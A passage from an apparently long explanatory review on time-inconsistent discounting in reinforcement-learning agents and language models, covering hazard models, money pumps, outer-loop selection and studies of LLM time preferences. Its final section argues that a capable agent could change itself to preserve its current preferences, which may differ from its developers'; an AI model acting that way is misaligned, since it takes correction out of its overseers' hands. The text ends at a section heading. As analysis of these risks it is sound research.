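When the hazard rate is unknown, training on a consistent objective can produce a memoryless policy that reverses its preferences. Suppose the environment draws a hazard rate once per episode from the exponential prior with a mean of 1 per day, and training uses the plain return. The agent survives to day 1 with probability 1/2 and to day 2 with probability 1/3. It meets the offer "16 now or 30 tomorrow" on day 0 in a fraction p of episodes and on day 1 in the rest. Without a clock or memory, it must respond the same way on both days.

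| Day of the offer | Share of episodes | Average from taking the 16 | Average from waiting for the 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | p | 16 | 15 |
| Day 1 | 1 − p | 8 | 10 |
| Both | 1 | 8 + 8p | 10 + 5p |

The day-1 averages include the episodes in which the agent died before the offer came. Taking the 16 is a better policy than waiting when p is above 2/3. When p = 0.8, for example, it yields 14.4 on average, compared with 14 for waiting.

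Now suppose that some episodes instead begin with a binding choice between 16 on day 1 and 30 on day 2. This offer looks different from the other one, so the policy can respond to it separately. The 16 is worth 8 and the 30 is worth 10, so the agent learns to choose the 30. But when it faces the same two rewards on day 1, it takes the 16. More training will not remove this preference reversal, because no memoryless policy scores higher.

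This agent behaves time-inconsistently, but its objective is consistent and its choice is sensible given what it can observe. With p = 0.8, 80 of every 100 episodes present the offer on day 0, and 10 of the other 20 last long enough to present it on day 1. When the agent meets the offer, it should therefore assign an 89 percent probability to day 0. Averaged over the two days, the 30 then has a 52 percent chance of arriving, so its expected value is 15.6, which is less than 16. The agent takes the 16 on day 1 because it has no record of having already survived a day, which would have changed its choice.

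An experimenter could distinguish this limit on information from an inconsistent objective by adding the date to the agent's observations and training it further. The agent would learn to take the 16 on day 0 and wait on day 1, which raises its average to 14.8. If the training objective instead restarted hyperbolic weights at each step, the agent would keep taking the 16 on day 1 even with the date. Memory works as well as the date, since a memory of one uneventful day is enough to identify day 1.

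Game theorists call this kind of forgetting imperfect recall. *A Bridge between Polynomial Optimization and Games with Imperfect Recall* (2020) distinguishes several forms. One is signal loss, in which an agent forgets something it observed, as the agent above does. Another is absent-mindedness, in which an agent can meet the same situation twice in one episode without knowing whether it has been there before.

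Absent-mindedness can make an agent want to change its plan even if it doesn't discount at all. In Piccione and Rubinstein's 1997 example, an absent-minded driver comes to two exits that look the same. Leaving at the first is worth 0, leaving at the second is worth 4, and missing both is worth 1. If the driver cannot randomise, the best plan is never to leave. But a driver who reaches an exit and thinks it equally likely to be either one will expect an average of 2 from leaving. If he acts on this, he leaves at the first exit and gets 0.

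Training on the return can avoid this mistake because it scores the policy over the whole drive. The best policy is to drive on with probability two thirds at each exit, which gives an average return of 1.33. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) notes that agents with imperfect recall may need to randomise like this, while those with perfect recall never need to. According to *Solution Concepts in A-Loss Recall Games* (2016), an agent with imperfect recall may choose the best action in every situation and still miss the best overall plan, even if it is not absent-minded. Giving a policy memory can therefore improve its plans as well as remove reversals.

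Developers may nevertheless want an agent to forget. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) describes a driving assistant that steps in when a person makes a serious error. It has to judge how well the person drives, but it is not allowed to store information about them.

Conversely, an agent without memory may still learn to track time. *Interval timing in deep reinforcement learning agents* (2019) describes a network with no internal memory that learned to time intervals by going through a fixed sequence of movements, using its observations to track its progress. *Chronocooked* (2026) is a benchmark of how well agents time intervals. Such a test would help establish whether a nominally memoryless agent lacks the information it needs to be consistent.

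### Hyperbolic values from many exponential ones

Fedus and colleagues designed their 2019 agent for environments with an unknown hazard. They expected hyperbolic discounting to help most when the hazard rate varies between episodes and the agent faces real choices between near and distant rewards.

They built on Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action. It updates each estimate using the reward that follows plus γ times the estimated value of the next situation. This shortcut, called the Bellman equation, works because exponential weights multiply, so the weight for two days is the weight for one day squared. With hyperbolic discounting and k = 1, the weight for one day is 1/2, but the weight for two days is 1/3 instead of 1/4.

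*Beyond the Bellman Recursion* (2026) describes exponential discounting as the case where weights have two separate properties. They multiply across successive periods, and they depend only on delay. A hyperbola that restarts at each decision has only the second property. If an agent instead updates its beliefs after surviving, its weights have only the first. For example, if its weight is 1/2 from Monday to Tuesday and 2/3 from Tuesday to Wednesday, its weight from Monday to Wednesday is their product, 1/3, but the weight for a one-day delay depends on the date.

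Fedus and colleagues got around the problem by averaging estimates made under many values of γ, much like the committee of exponential discounters. The average of γ^t over all γ between 0 and 1 is exactly 1/(1 + t). Ten evenly spaced values from 0.05 to 0.95 come close, giving weights of 0.5 for one day and 0.3325 for two. For other values of k, the average weights each γ in proportion to (1/k)γ^(1/k − 1). The researchers used more values near 1 but capped the largest, because values too close to 1 can make learning unstable.

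#### Pathworld

They first tested the method in Pathworld, a simple environment where the agent picks one of several paths and follows it to the end. Path i takes i² steps and gives a reward of i. Training had no hazard and used hyperbolic weights with k = 0.05. In testing, the rewards were unweighted, but the environment drew a hazard rate for each episode from the exponential prior with mean 0.05.

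When the agent's hazard prior matched the environment's, its estimates of the paths' values had a mean squared error of 0.002. Agents with a single γ had errors of 0.566 or more, but one with γ = 0.975 still picked the right path. By the formulas, paths 4 and 5 are equally good, each worth 2.22, and this agent would overvalue them at 2.67 and 2.66. It would undervalue long paths. For example, a 100-step path that pays 10 is worth 1.67, but the agent would value it at 0.80. It could therefore choose badly if the best paths were unavailable.

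The method is also less accurate if the prior is wrong. The error was 0.493 with k at twice the correct value and 0.814 with k at half the correct value, compared with 0.566 for the best agent with a single γ. When the hazard came from a uniform distribution instead, the hyperbolic agent had an error of 0.235, compared with 0.266 for γ = 0.975. So the hyperbola's large advantage depends on knowing the hazard distribution well.

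Pathworld cannot test for preference reversals because the agent makes only one decision. At the start of an episode, date-based and delay-based weights are identical, so they favour the same path. Telling them apart would require letting the agent leave a long path halfway for a smaller reward nearby.

#### Atari games

Fedus and colleagues then added the method to Rainbow, a strong Q-learning agent, and tested it on Atari video games. The method improved Rainbow's results in 14 of 19 games, with three training runs per game. To find out why, they built another agent that learned the same set of values but acted on the estimates for a single γ. It did nearly as well, with no significant difference. The improvement seems to come from learning several values at once, an auxiliary task that helps the network learn, rather than from acting on hyperbolic values. The games also contain little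 of the hazard that would favour hyperbolic discounting. The main added risk is that the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action.

Moghimi and colleagues later compared this approach with their own method, in which the policy depends on time. Their method reached high returns faster and outperformed the earlier one. This fits the calculation above, in which having a clock lets the agent collect more reward under the same consistent objective.

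#### Replacing the hyperbola

Moore and colleagues found a practical reason to prefer exponential discounting in an AI's model of a person, though not in the AI's own objective. In their simulations, an AI decides when to nudge a simulated person towards a distant goal, such as completing physiotherapy. The person discounts hyperbolically, and each nudge temporarily makes them more patient.

The researchers derived a value of γ from the person's k that, under their assumptions, never causes the AI to miss a necessary nudge. This value also causes fewer unnecessary nudges than the usual substitute, γ = e^(−k), which treats the average hazard rate as if it were known. When the AI had to learn how the environment worked as it went along, it did better with an exponential model than with a hyperbolic one, even if it knew the person's true k. With the hyperbolic model, the AI predicted the person's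 values more accurately but missed more necessary nudges.

These were small simulated tasks, and the result concerns predicting someone else's choices. But it shows that a more accurate discount function does not always produce better decisions when an agent is still learning. If this also holds for an agent's own objective, a developer might keep exponential weights even where the hazard is unknown, which would avoid one source of reversals.

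### Traders who exploit a reversal

An agent that reverses its preferences can lose reward to a money pump, a series of trades that each seem worthwhile to the agent but together leave it worse off. Suppose a naive agent with delay-based hyperbolic weights and k = 1 owns a payment of 16 due on Tuesday and has a few units to spend.

1. On Monday, a trader offers to replace the 16 with 30 on Wednesday for a fee of 1. The agent values the 30 at 10 and the 16 at 8, so it accepts.
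2. On Tuesday, the trader offers to swap back for a fee of 0.5. The agent now values the 16 at 16 and the 30 at 15, so it accepts again.

The agent ends up with the 16 it already had, minus 1.5 in fees. The trader could have charged almost 2 on Monday and almost 1 on Tuesday. Repeating the trick requires a new pair of rewards. The trick is also risky for the trader, because if the agent keeps the 30, the trader has given up 30 in return for 16 and a fee of 1.

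A sophisticated agent avoids this pump. On Monday, it foresees that it would later swap back, so the first trade would bring it only 15.5 on Tuesday. That is worth 7.75 on Monday, or 6.75 after Monday's fee. Keeping the 16 is worth 8, so the agent declines the trade.

It can still lose heavily because of its inconsistency, since it would give up an open choice between the 16 and the 30 for any guaranteed Wednesday payment above 24. A trader who can enforce the contract could offer it 25 and keep the remaining 5 of the 30. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) cites a related result from economics showing that sophisticated agents with quasi-hyperbolic preferences save less than exponential discounters.

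Competition among traders can limit these losses, since a rival could offer the agent 26 or more. In the model of *Competitive Credit and Present Bias* (2026), borrowers have mistaken beliefs about their own discounting, but the timing of their consumption is often close to what would be best for an agent with a known, constant discount factor whose lender only breaks even. An inconsistent agent in a competitive market may therefore face less pressure to change than one that deals with a single trader.

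The effect of including such a trader in training depends on the objective. If the objective is the plain return, swapping back on Tuesday lowers it by 14.5, of which 0.5 is the trader's fee. The trader adds little to the penalty but can make reversals much more frequent in training by always offering amounts that trigger one. Random offers would trigger a reversal only one time in six.

If the weights restart at each action, Tuesday's credit still favours swapping back, by 15.5 to 15. Monday's credit favours refusing the first trade, by 8 to 6.75. Training therefore teaches the agent to refuse the first trade, which makes it harder to exploit, but the agent remains inconsistent because its Tuesday preference doesn't change.

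### Selection across episodes

Developers often train several agents and keep the best, which adds another form of selection. *Non-myopia stories*, an online essay, describes this as two loops. The inner loop uses gradients to reinforce whatever earns more reward within an episode. The outer loop copies the more successful agents, so it can favour behaviour that improves results across episodes.

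The two loops can favour different choices. Suppose the inner loop uses delay-based hyperbolic weights and trains agents to take the 16 on Tuesday. If the outer loop ranks agents by their total through Wednesday, it copies those that waited for the 30, but if it ranks them on Tuesday night, it copies those that took the 16.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed that an outer loop can make agents more far-sighted than their inner objective. The outer loop was population-based training, which trains many agents side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth.

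In one test, an agent repeatedly chose to cooperate or defect. Cooperating reduced its immediate reward by 1/2 but increased its reward at the next step by 1. The inner loop used γ = 0, so it optimized only immediate reward and should have trained every agent to defect. Without an outer loop, the agents almost always defected. With population-based training, agents in large populations often cooperated, especially when the outer loop intervened frequently. A large population is more likely to contain an unusually cooperative agent, and frequent interventions give the outer loop more chances to copy it.

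Agents cooperated even when the outer loop intervened after every step and scored them only on their latest reward. Krueger and colleagues suggest that an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step, so its latest reward includes the benefit of that earlier choice. The outer loop then copies the agent without measuring future rewards.

Separate experiments tested the two explanations. When an outer loop that maximised total reward over each interval replaced population-based training, agents cooperated only if the interval was longer than one step. In another experiment, a Q-learner with γ = 0 and no outer loop cooperated 80 to 90 percent of the time in three of five runs. It could not observe its previous action, so it attributed to its current cooperation some of the reward that its earlier cooperation had produced. Training can therefore depart from its stated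 discount factor even without selection across agents.

Moving agents between copies of the environment at every step largely prevented this, because each agent's cooperation then benefited another agent. However, with ten agents and an intervention after every step, up to 20 percent of actions were still cooperative. The remedy also failed in a simulated news recommender, where population-based training made predictions more accurate but caused larger changes in users' interests.

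An agent with γ = 0 is extremely impatient but still time-consistent, so these experiments concern how far ahead agents look, not whether they reverse their choices. *Non-myopia stories* suggests that developers may select in a similar way when they adjust training settings and keep what works. The essay describes this selection as weaker than a formal outer loop and leaves open whether it is strong enough to matter.

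### Forecasting errors that look like discounting

An agent that values rewards equally at all dates can still seem to discount hyperbolically if it has trouble predicting future rewards. *Myopia and Discounting* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2017) models an agent that gets a noisy estimate of how good each reward will be. The estimate is right on average but less precise for more distant rewards. The agent combines it with a prior about how good such rewards usually are, and relies more on the prior when the estimate is noisier.

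If rewards average zero and the variance of the noise grows in proportion to the delay, the agent's average estimate of a reward t days away is the true value times 1/(1 + αt). α is the variance of the noise at a delay of one day, divided by the variance of rewards.

With α = 1, the agent's estimates on Monday average 8 for the 16 and 10 for the 30. On Tuesday they average 16 and 15. A hyperbolic discounter gives the rewards these same values. The agent's choices vary because its impressions do. If rewards in general have a standard deviation of 20, it chooses the 16 about 44 percent of the time on Monday and 54 percent on Tuesday.

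Gabaix and Laibson's agent has no reason to commit itself in advance, because it expects to know more later. On average across the rewards it might face, it chooses better on Tuesday, although it chooses worse with these particular amounts. By offering it a chance to commit, an experimenter could distinguish it from a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter, which will give up some reward to commit, but not from a naive one.

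The reversal also depends on the agent's prior. If such rewards average 20 instead of zero, the agent's average estimates for the smaller and larger rewards are 18 and 23.3 on Monday, then 16 and 25 on Tuesday, so it usually prefers the larger reward of 30 on both days.

Better prediction reduces this kind of discounting. With α = 0.1, the average estimates are 14.5 and 25 on Monday, then 16 and 27.3 on Tuesday, and the reversal disappears. But moderately better prediction can also create a reversal before further improvement removes it. With rewards that average zero, the average estimates produce a reversal only when α is between 0.875 and 7. Above 7, the agent is so uncertain about the future that it prefers the 16 on both days.

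Gabaix and Laibson cite evidence that discounting depends on familiarity with the task. In one experiment, monkeys discounted delayed rewards by about 10 percent per second in an abstract task, but very little in a foraging task with the same timing. In other studies, people procrastinated less on tasks they had more experience with. These findings fit the model, though familiarity could affect patience in other ways.

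Training may have a similar effect on an AI agent, since better predictions usually help it earn more reward. If so, the agent should discount less in the kinds of tasks it was trained on than in unfamiliar ones. This would not explain a preference reversal when the exact amounts and dates are given, because the agent then has nothing to forecast.

### Predicted effects by condition

The predictions below assume that the agent explores enough to try waiting. Most come from calculation, and the related experiments measured returns or patience instead of preference reversals.

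| Condition | Predicted effect on reversals | Tested? |
|---|---|---|
| Plain return, real trade-offs, plan and outcome in one episode, clock | Removes them | Calculated |
| No trade-offs between sooner and later | Leaves them alone | Calculated |
| Separate grades for the plan and its execution | Can create them | Calculated |
| Unknown hazard that lasts all episode, no clock or memory | Creates them if early offers are common enough | Calculated |
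| The same hazard, with a clock or memory | Removes them | Partly: Moghimi and colleagues found higher returns with a time-dependent policy |
| Hyperbolic weights that restart at each step, policy can tell the offers apart | Creates them | Calculated |
| Trader in training, plain return | Removes them faster | Calculated |
| Trader in training, weights that restart at each step | Leaves them, but teaches the agent to avoid the trade | Calculated |
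| Outer loop that rewards long-run totals | Weakens them by favouring patience | Partly: Krueger and colleagues tested patience |
| Better forecasts of future rewards | Eventually removes those due to noise | Partly: Gabaix and Laibson cite evidence on patience in people and animals |

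## Do trained agents and language models show reversals?

No published experiment appears to have shown a trained agent or a language model reversing a choice merely because time has passed, but hardly any could have detected a reversal. Reinforcement learning researchers have mostly measured returns, and in Fedus and colleagues' Pathworld the agent makes only one decision per episode. Researchers who study language models have measured how steeply a model discounts money in hypothetical questions, nearly always at a single moment. Some models answer roughly as a hyperbolic discounter would, while others give answers that fit no sensible discount function.

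### From choices to a discount curve

To measure a model's discounting, a researcher offers it many pairs of sooner and later rewards. Suppose the model switches from preferring $1,000 now to preferring a payment in ten months when the later payment reaches $1,500. A reward ten months away then has 1,000/1,500, or 2/3, of the weight of an immediate one. Repeating this for other delays gives more points on the discount curve. Language models usually answer with some randomness, so the researcher uses the amount at which the model chooses each option half the time as the switching point.

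The researcher then finds the discount function that best fits these points. For the hyperbola 1/(1 + kt), a weight of 2/3 at ten months gives k = 0.05 per month. An exponential with γ = 0.96 per month passes through the same point, so the researcher needs more than one delay to tell the two apart. At 60 months, the hyperbola gives a weight of 0.25 and the exponential about 0.09. The value of k depends on the unit of time, so 0.05 per month is about 0.0016 per day.

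### Curves that look hyperbolic

*Utility Engineering* (2025) reports the clearest hyperbolic discounting. The researchers had models choose between $1,000 now and an amount from $500 to $30,000 after 1 to 60 months. A hyperbola fitted the answers of OpenAI's GPT-4o closely, while an exponential fitted them poorly. The hyperbolic fit improved with model size, and the exponential fit got worse. This trend covers only models whose answers formed a consistent curve, because the researchers excluded the rest.

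They also inferred from the hyperbolic shape that larger models place considerable weight on the distant future. The shape alone does not imply this, because the weight also depends on how steep the discount curve is. A hyperbola with k = 1 per month gives a reward 60 months away a weight of 0.016, while an exponential with γ = 0.99 per month gives it 0.55.

Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, used the Kirby questionnaire, a standard set of 27 choices between money now and more money later. They found discount rates (k) below 0.005 per day in language models, compared with about 0.013 in people. Offered $40 today or $60 in 50 days, a person with k = 0.013 values the later $60 at about $36 today and takes the $40, while a model with k = 0.005 values it at $48 and chooses the $60.

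Asking the models to reason step by step made one with 4 billion parameters more present-biased and one with 8 billion more patient. The smaller model may only have become less patient, though. Every choice in the questionnaire is between an immediate reward and a delayed one, so an exponential discounter who became less patient would also get a higher k.

By contrast, the earlier study *LLM economicus?* (2024) found that all the language models it tested discounted more steeply than people. It fitted hyperbolic discount curves to the models' answers in 217 settings, with amounts up to $1,000 and delays from one month to 50 years. Training may have made models more patient since then, but the two studies also used different models, questions and delays, so the contrast is weak evidence of a trend.

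#### Interest rates or impatience?

A model can also produce a discount curve by calculating interest. *Artificial Finance* (Erdem and Ashok, 2025) put 14 questions from an international survey to seven models, 100 times each, and compared the answers with those from 53 countries. Two of the questions were how much money in one year, and how much in ten years, would be worth the same as $100 today. Under quasi-hyperbolic discounting, δ is the ninth root of the one-year sum divided by the ten-year sum, and β can then be calculated from δ and the one-year sum.

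The models' median answers were $105 after one year and $259 after ten, which give δ = 0.90 and β = 1.05. The medians for countries and models together were $200 and $1,000, which give δ = 0.84 and β = 0.60. A β below 1 produces the familiar reversal towards the sooner reward, while a β above 1 produces a reversal towards the later one. With the models' median figures, an agent choosing well in advance would prefer $100 to $110 a year later, but would prefer to wait for the $110 once the $100 became available.

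The models could have given these answers without any such preference, by calculating each one from a plausible interest rate and using a higher rate for the longer investment. At 5 percent interest, $100 becomes $105 in a year, and at 10 percent, compounded annually, it becomes $259 in ten years. The highest median answer to the ten-year question, $310, corresponds to 12 percent.

The parameter estimates also need checking. Erdem and Ashok report δ above 1 for several models, which would mean that those models value money more the later it arrives. This is hard to reconcile with their table of median answers, where every model's answer is at most $110 for a one-year delay and at least $150 for a ten-year delay. Under their formula, those answers imply a δ below 0.97.

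### Answers that fit no discount function

Many models do not discount coherently even within one session. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3 families on two sets of choices. In one set, the sooner reward always came today and the later one, worth about $25, $55 or $85, came after 7 to 180 days. In the other, both rewards could be in the future, for example $20 in 14 days or $25 in 28 days.

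The researchers used each model's choices to estimate how often it would wait for any combination of extra delay and extra money. Someone who discounts should require more money for a longer delay. The estimates for most models did not show this pattern. With step-by-step reasoning turned on, Qwen3-4B required less extra money as the delay grew. Only Qwen3-8B clearly showed the expected pattern, with or without reasoning, although reasoning changed how much extra money it required.

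A hyperbolic discounter would also require more money for longer delays, so these failures are not hyperbolic discounting. Reasoning did not reliably fix them, even though it made models more consistent on Tak and colleagues' general tests of rational choice. Fitting a hyperbola to incoherent answers would still produce a value of k, but that value would not describe a stable preference.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues found a related failure when they added deadlines. They gave 30 models 960 prompts about an investment that paid either $20,000 in six months or at least $100,000 in ten years. If the money had to arrive within one to five years, only the $20,000 would come in time. Their main model, a version of Qwen3-4B, still chose the later payment 47 to 53 percent of the time. Its choices depended on the order of the options, and the size of the later payment made almost no difference.

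Only frontier models chose coherently in 95 to 100 percent of cases: Anthropic's Claude models, OpenAI's o3, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Mini, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even so, the smaller Claude models relied on a simple rule that failed at longer deadlines. This is a test of competence, because no discount function can justify choosing a payment that arrives too late to be useful. But a model that fails it may also be responding to the order of the options, rather than their dates, on a discounting questionnaire.

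Prompt wording also affects models' choices. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) measured how far a model's choices shift between present-oriented and future-oriented prompts. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini, chose later rewards under the future-oriented prompts, but adapted only partly to the identity or location of the person in the prompt. If such a model reverses a choice during a long task, the cause may be text it has processed since making that choice.

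Researchers can also alter a model's patience by changing its internal activations. Rios-Sialer and colleagues added a vector to the activations at one layer of their main model, which raised the odds of a long-term completion over a short-term one by a factor of about 3.4. *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2026) applied the same technique to a user's question about taking money now or later, with 768 responses per condition. A developer could use this technique to make a model more patient, but even a very patient agent can reverse its choices.

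### What one moment can reveal

In most of these studies, researchers ask a model all their questions at a single point in time, so they can find diminishing impatience but cannot observe a reversal. Halevy made the same complaint about experiments on people. *Utility Engineering* infers even diminishing impatience indirectly, from the shape of the fitted curve, because the sooner reward in its questions is always immediate.

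For a language model outside a long task, diminishing impatience leads to preference reversals. Once a model's parameters stop changing, nothing in a fresh session shows that months have passed since the last one, so its preferences are time-invariant apart from random variation.

That inference fails in a long task. An agent choosing at step 50 normally has a record of the first 49 steps, perhaps including its own plan. It may follow the plan because the plan is in the record, or abandon it because of something it learned. Answers from separate sessions provide little evidence about either possibility.

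Tak and colleagues' second set of choices comes closest to a direct test of diminishing impatience, since it includes 14-day waits starting today, in 14 days and in 28 days. But their fitted pattern depends only on the length of the wait, so it does not distinguish the three. The amounts are also unsuitable for testing patient models. A person with k = 0.013 per day would choose differently when the wait starts later for only two of the seven pairs of amounts, $6 versus $7 and $34 versus $45. A model with k at or below 0.005 would wait in all of these comparisons, even if its discounting were perfectly hyperbolic.

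A model's answers to questions about money may also have little to do with how it acts as an agent. The model receives no money, and in some studies it is advising a user instead of choosing for itself. A value of k per day does not convert into a discount per step either. An agent might take a hundred steps in ten minutes, and at k = 0.005 per day, a reward would lose almost none of its value in that time.

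### A marshmallow test for language models

Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, gave models a repeated choice based on the Stanford marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one treat now or wait and get two. At each of 20 steps, the model could claim a reward of 1 and end the episode, or wait. If it waited through all 20 steps, it received 2. The model could see which step it had reached.

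Eight models, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B, claimed the reward early in 14,025 of 84,540 episodes, about one in six. Around 6 percent of all episodes ended at the first step, and claims became rarer after that. Some models hardly ever claimed, some did so mainly at the start, and Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral-Small had a second period of frequent claims near the end.

Hyperbolic discounting could explain the first kind of claim but not the late ones. Suppose the final reward is 20 steps away and the model weights it by 1/(1 + 20k). Claiming is worth 1 at any step, and waiting is initially worth 2/(1 + 20k), so the model should claim at once if k is above 0.05 and wait if k is lower. Waiting becomes more attractive as the delay shrinks, so an agent that prefers to wait at the first step should also wait at every later step. This holds for any fixed discount function that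 falls with delay.

Late claims must have another cause. They could be random, since a model that claimed by chance at 1 percent of its steps would end 18 percent of its episodes early. The model may also be role-playing. When the prompt gave it the persona of a child, the odds of claiming at any given step were 8.65 times as high as with an adult persona, and with an elderly persona they were 5.6 times as high.

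The explanations models wrote before claiming also changed over the episode. Early on, the models mostly described temptation, and later they more often described fatigue or weighed costs and benefits. Bogdanov and colleagues think the shift most likely comes from the way people write about self-control, although the task also gives more cues about waiting as it goes on. This fits the idea that models learn some behaviour by imitating people, but it does not show that they learned a discount function that way.

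The researchers also counted explanations that argued both for waiting and for claiming. These contradictions appeared in 0.8 percent of early claims and 2.8 percent of late ones. A contradiction within one explanation is not a preference reversal. To look for a reversal, the researchers would have had to ask the model beforehand whether it wanted to bind itself to waiting, which they did not do. There seems to be no published test that offers a language model the same pair of rewards before a task and again during it.

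### Keeping to a plan is not proof of consistency

A model that always kept to its plans might still have inconsistent preferences. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes such a case. Besides the naive and sophisticated agents from the start of this discussion, it considers a third kind of hyperbolic discounter, the resolute agent, which keeps to the plan that was best at the start and ignores any later change in its preferences.

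In their example, an agent can buy a gym membership, which gives a reward of −1. At the next step it can either exercise, which gives −16 and then 30 one step later, or go home. If a reward t steps away is weighted by 1/(1 + t), buying the membership and exercising is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1 at the start. Once the agent is at the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so it would rather go home.

| Hyperbolic agent | What it does | Exponential agent that does the same |
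|---|---|---|
| Resolute | buys the membership and exercises | γ = 0.9 |
| Naive | buys the membership, then goes home | none |
| Sophisticated | never buys the membership | γ = 0.5 |

Only the naive agent visibly abandons a plan. To an observer, the resolute agent would look like a patient exponential discounter and the sophisticated agent like an impatient one. The observer could distinguish the sophisticated agent from an impatient exponential discounter if the gym offered a membership that makes exercise compulsory. The sophisticated agent values the membership at 1 and buys it, while the exponential agent with γ = 0.5 values it at −1.5 and refuses.

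A different obstacle arises in inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer an agent's rewards from its behaviour. Skalse and Abate prove that when the agent discounts non-exponentially, its behaviour leaves the rewards too uncertain to predict what an exponential discounter with the same rewards would do. This holds even if the observer knows the agent's discount function and has unlimited data from one environment. Their theorems do not rule out inferring the discount function itself, and an experimenter who sets the rewards avoids much of the problem.

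Resolute behaviour is a serious possibility for language models. A model trained to follow instructions may complete a plan because the plan is in its instructions, even if it would choose differently without them. So although Bogdanov and colleagues' models waited to the end in five out of every six episodes, this is weak evidence that the models have consistent preferences.

### Models before and after training

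Giving one model the same test at several stages of training would provide the most direct evidence of what training changes. No published study seems to have compared time preference in a base model, which has only learned to predict text, with time preference in its later versions.

The nearest comparisons leave the effect of training unclear. Tak and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off, and compared a reasoning version of Olmo 3 with one trained to follow instructions. None of these is a base model. *Utility Engineering* compared models of different sizes, but these also differed in their data and training methods. If larger models' choices fit a hyperbola better, that may be because the models reproduce the pattern in human text more accurately or understand the questions better.

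### A test that could separate the explanations

The 16-or-30 example can be turned into such a test. The experimenter fixes the Wednesday payment at 30 and varies the Tuesday payment to find the agent's switch point, the smallest Tuesday payment it will take instead of waiting. In some episodes the agent makes a binding choice on Monday, and in others it chooses on Tuesday. If the Tuesday switch point is lower than Monday's, the agent reverses for any amount between the two. A test that used only a few preset amounts could miss that range.

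The experimenter should also vary the hazard and what the agent knows about time. In one condition the payments are guaranteed. In the others, the environment draws an unknown hazard rate for each episode from the exponential prior with a mean of 1 per day, and the agent either sees how much time has passed or does not. The table gives the Monday and Tuesday switch points for three agents that make the best use of what they know. In the last column, the Tuesday offer looks the same as an offer that comes on the first day in other episodes, and in 80 percent of the episodes with an open offer, it comes on the first day.

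| Agent | No hazard | Unknown hazard, time visible | Unknown hazard, time hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discounting | 30 and 30 | 20 and 20 | 20 and 15.6 |
| Exponential, γ = 0.5 | 15 and 15 | 10 and 10 | 10 and 7.8 |
| Hyperbolic, delay-based, k = 1 | 20 and 15 | 13.3 and 10 | 13.3 and 7.8 |

When the time is hidden, all three agents have a lower switch point on Tuesday. A reversal suggests delay-based weights only if it persists when the agent can see the time and also occurs when payments are guaranteed. A language model normally reads a record of everything it has done, so to hide the time, the experimenter would have to remove that record or replace it with a summary that doesn't reveal how long the record was.

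An agent that states a preference on Monday and can read it on Tuesday may also repeat it merely to match the text. Running the test with and without that statement would distinguish this resolute behaviour from consistent discount weights. Offering a commitment on Monday, such as a guaranteed 25 on Wednesday instead of the open choice between 16 and 30, would help detect a sophisticated agent. A naive agent would refuse it, and so would an exponential discounter with γ = 0.5.

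*EconEvals* (2025), a set of economic tests for language models, suggests two further checks. Its test of patience includes a reliability score, which shows whether a model's choices reflect a steady tendency or noise. It also includes a competency score, which shows whether the model can do a closely related task when given a single clear goal. To check competency here, the experimenter could tell the model to collect as much as possible by Wednesday. A model that still takes the 16 has misunderstood the task. The experimenter should also swap the order of the options and repeat each choice many times. Reliably detecting a change from 50 to 60 percent in how often the model waits takes about 400 independent runs on each day.

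The final step is to repeat the test on checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training. Base models are poor at following instructions, so the experimenter would compare the probabilities they assign to the two answers. Comparing successive checkpoints would show when the gap between the switch points changes, but not why. To find the cause, the experimenter could train copies of one base model on different objectives, such as the plain return, hyperbolic weights that restart at every step, and imitation of people's choices.

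Some of the offers should be held out of training. If training on the plain return closes the gap only for the offers the model practised on, it has corrected those particular choices and left the wider tendency in place. If the gap closes for the held-out offers too, training has removed the inconsistency more generally. If a gap opens in a copy that began without one, that copy's objective created it.

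## If training leaves the inconsistency in place, would the agent remove it itself?

A capable agent with time-inconsistent preferences would have a reason to remove the inconsistency. It would do so only if it foresaw its later choices, judged them by its current preferences and could change itself. The change would preserve whatever the agent wanted at the time, which may not be what its developers wanted. These claims rest on arguments and proofs about idealised agents, not on experiments with AI systems.

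### Counting discount functions

Miller and Yampolskiy consider an advanced AI whose utility function, which scores outcomes by how much the AI values them, emerges unplanned from its code. They argue that most ways of discounting the future are time-inconsistent, so an unplanned one will almost certainly be too.

Most discount functions are inconsistent if the agent weights rewards by delay, because only exponential ones are consistent. If the agent instead assigns a fixed weight to each date, every discount function is consistent. But we can infer little from these proportions about which functions a given training process reaches. Similarly, almost all real numbers are irrational, yet a program that counts items always returns a whole number. Training on the plain return rewards consistent choices however many inconsistent functions there are, and training with hyperbolic weights that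 restart at every action rewards reversals.

The argument also treats tiny inconsistencies like large ones. In *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting*, Callender compares the exponential weights 1, 0.5 and 0.25 with the weights 1, 0.5 and 0.24. The second set is technically inconsistent, but if the Wednesday payment is 30, an agent with those weights changes its mind only when the Tuesday payment is between 14.4 and 15. If the Tuesday payment is random between 0 and 30, the agent changes its mind on one offer in fifty, compared with one in six for the hyperbola.

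Miller and Yampolskiy describe a pressure towards consistency in agents that can borrow and lend at a fixed interest rate, which will discount money exponentially at that rate. At 20 percent a day, an agent promised 30 on Wednesday can borrow and spend 25 on Tuesday, so it should turn down the 16 even if it cares about nothing after Tuesday. It may still change its mind about when to spend the money.

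### Freezing today's ranking

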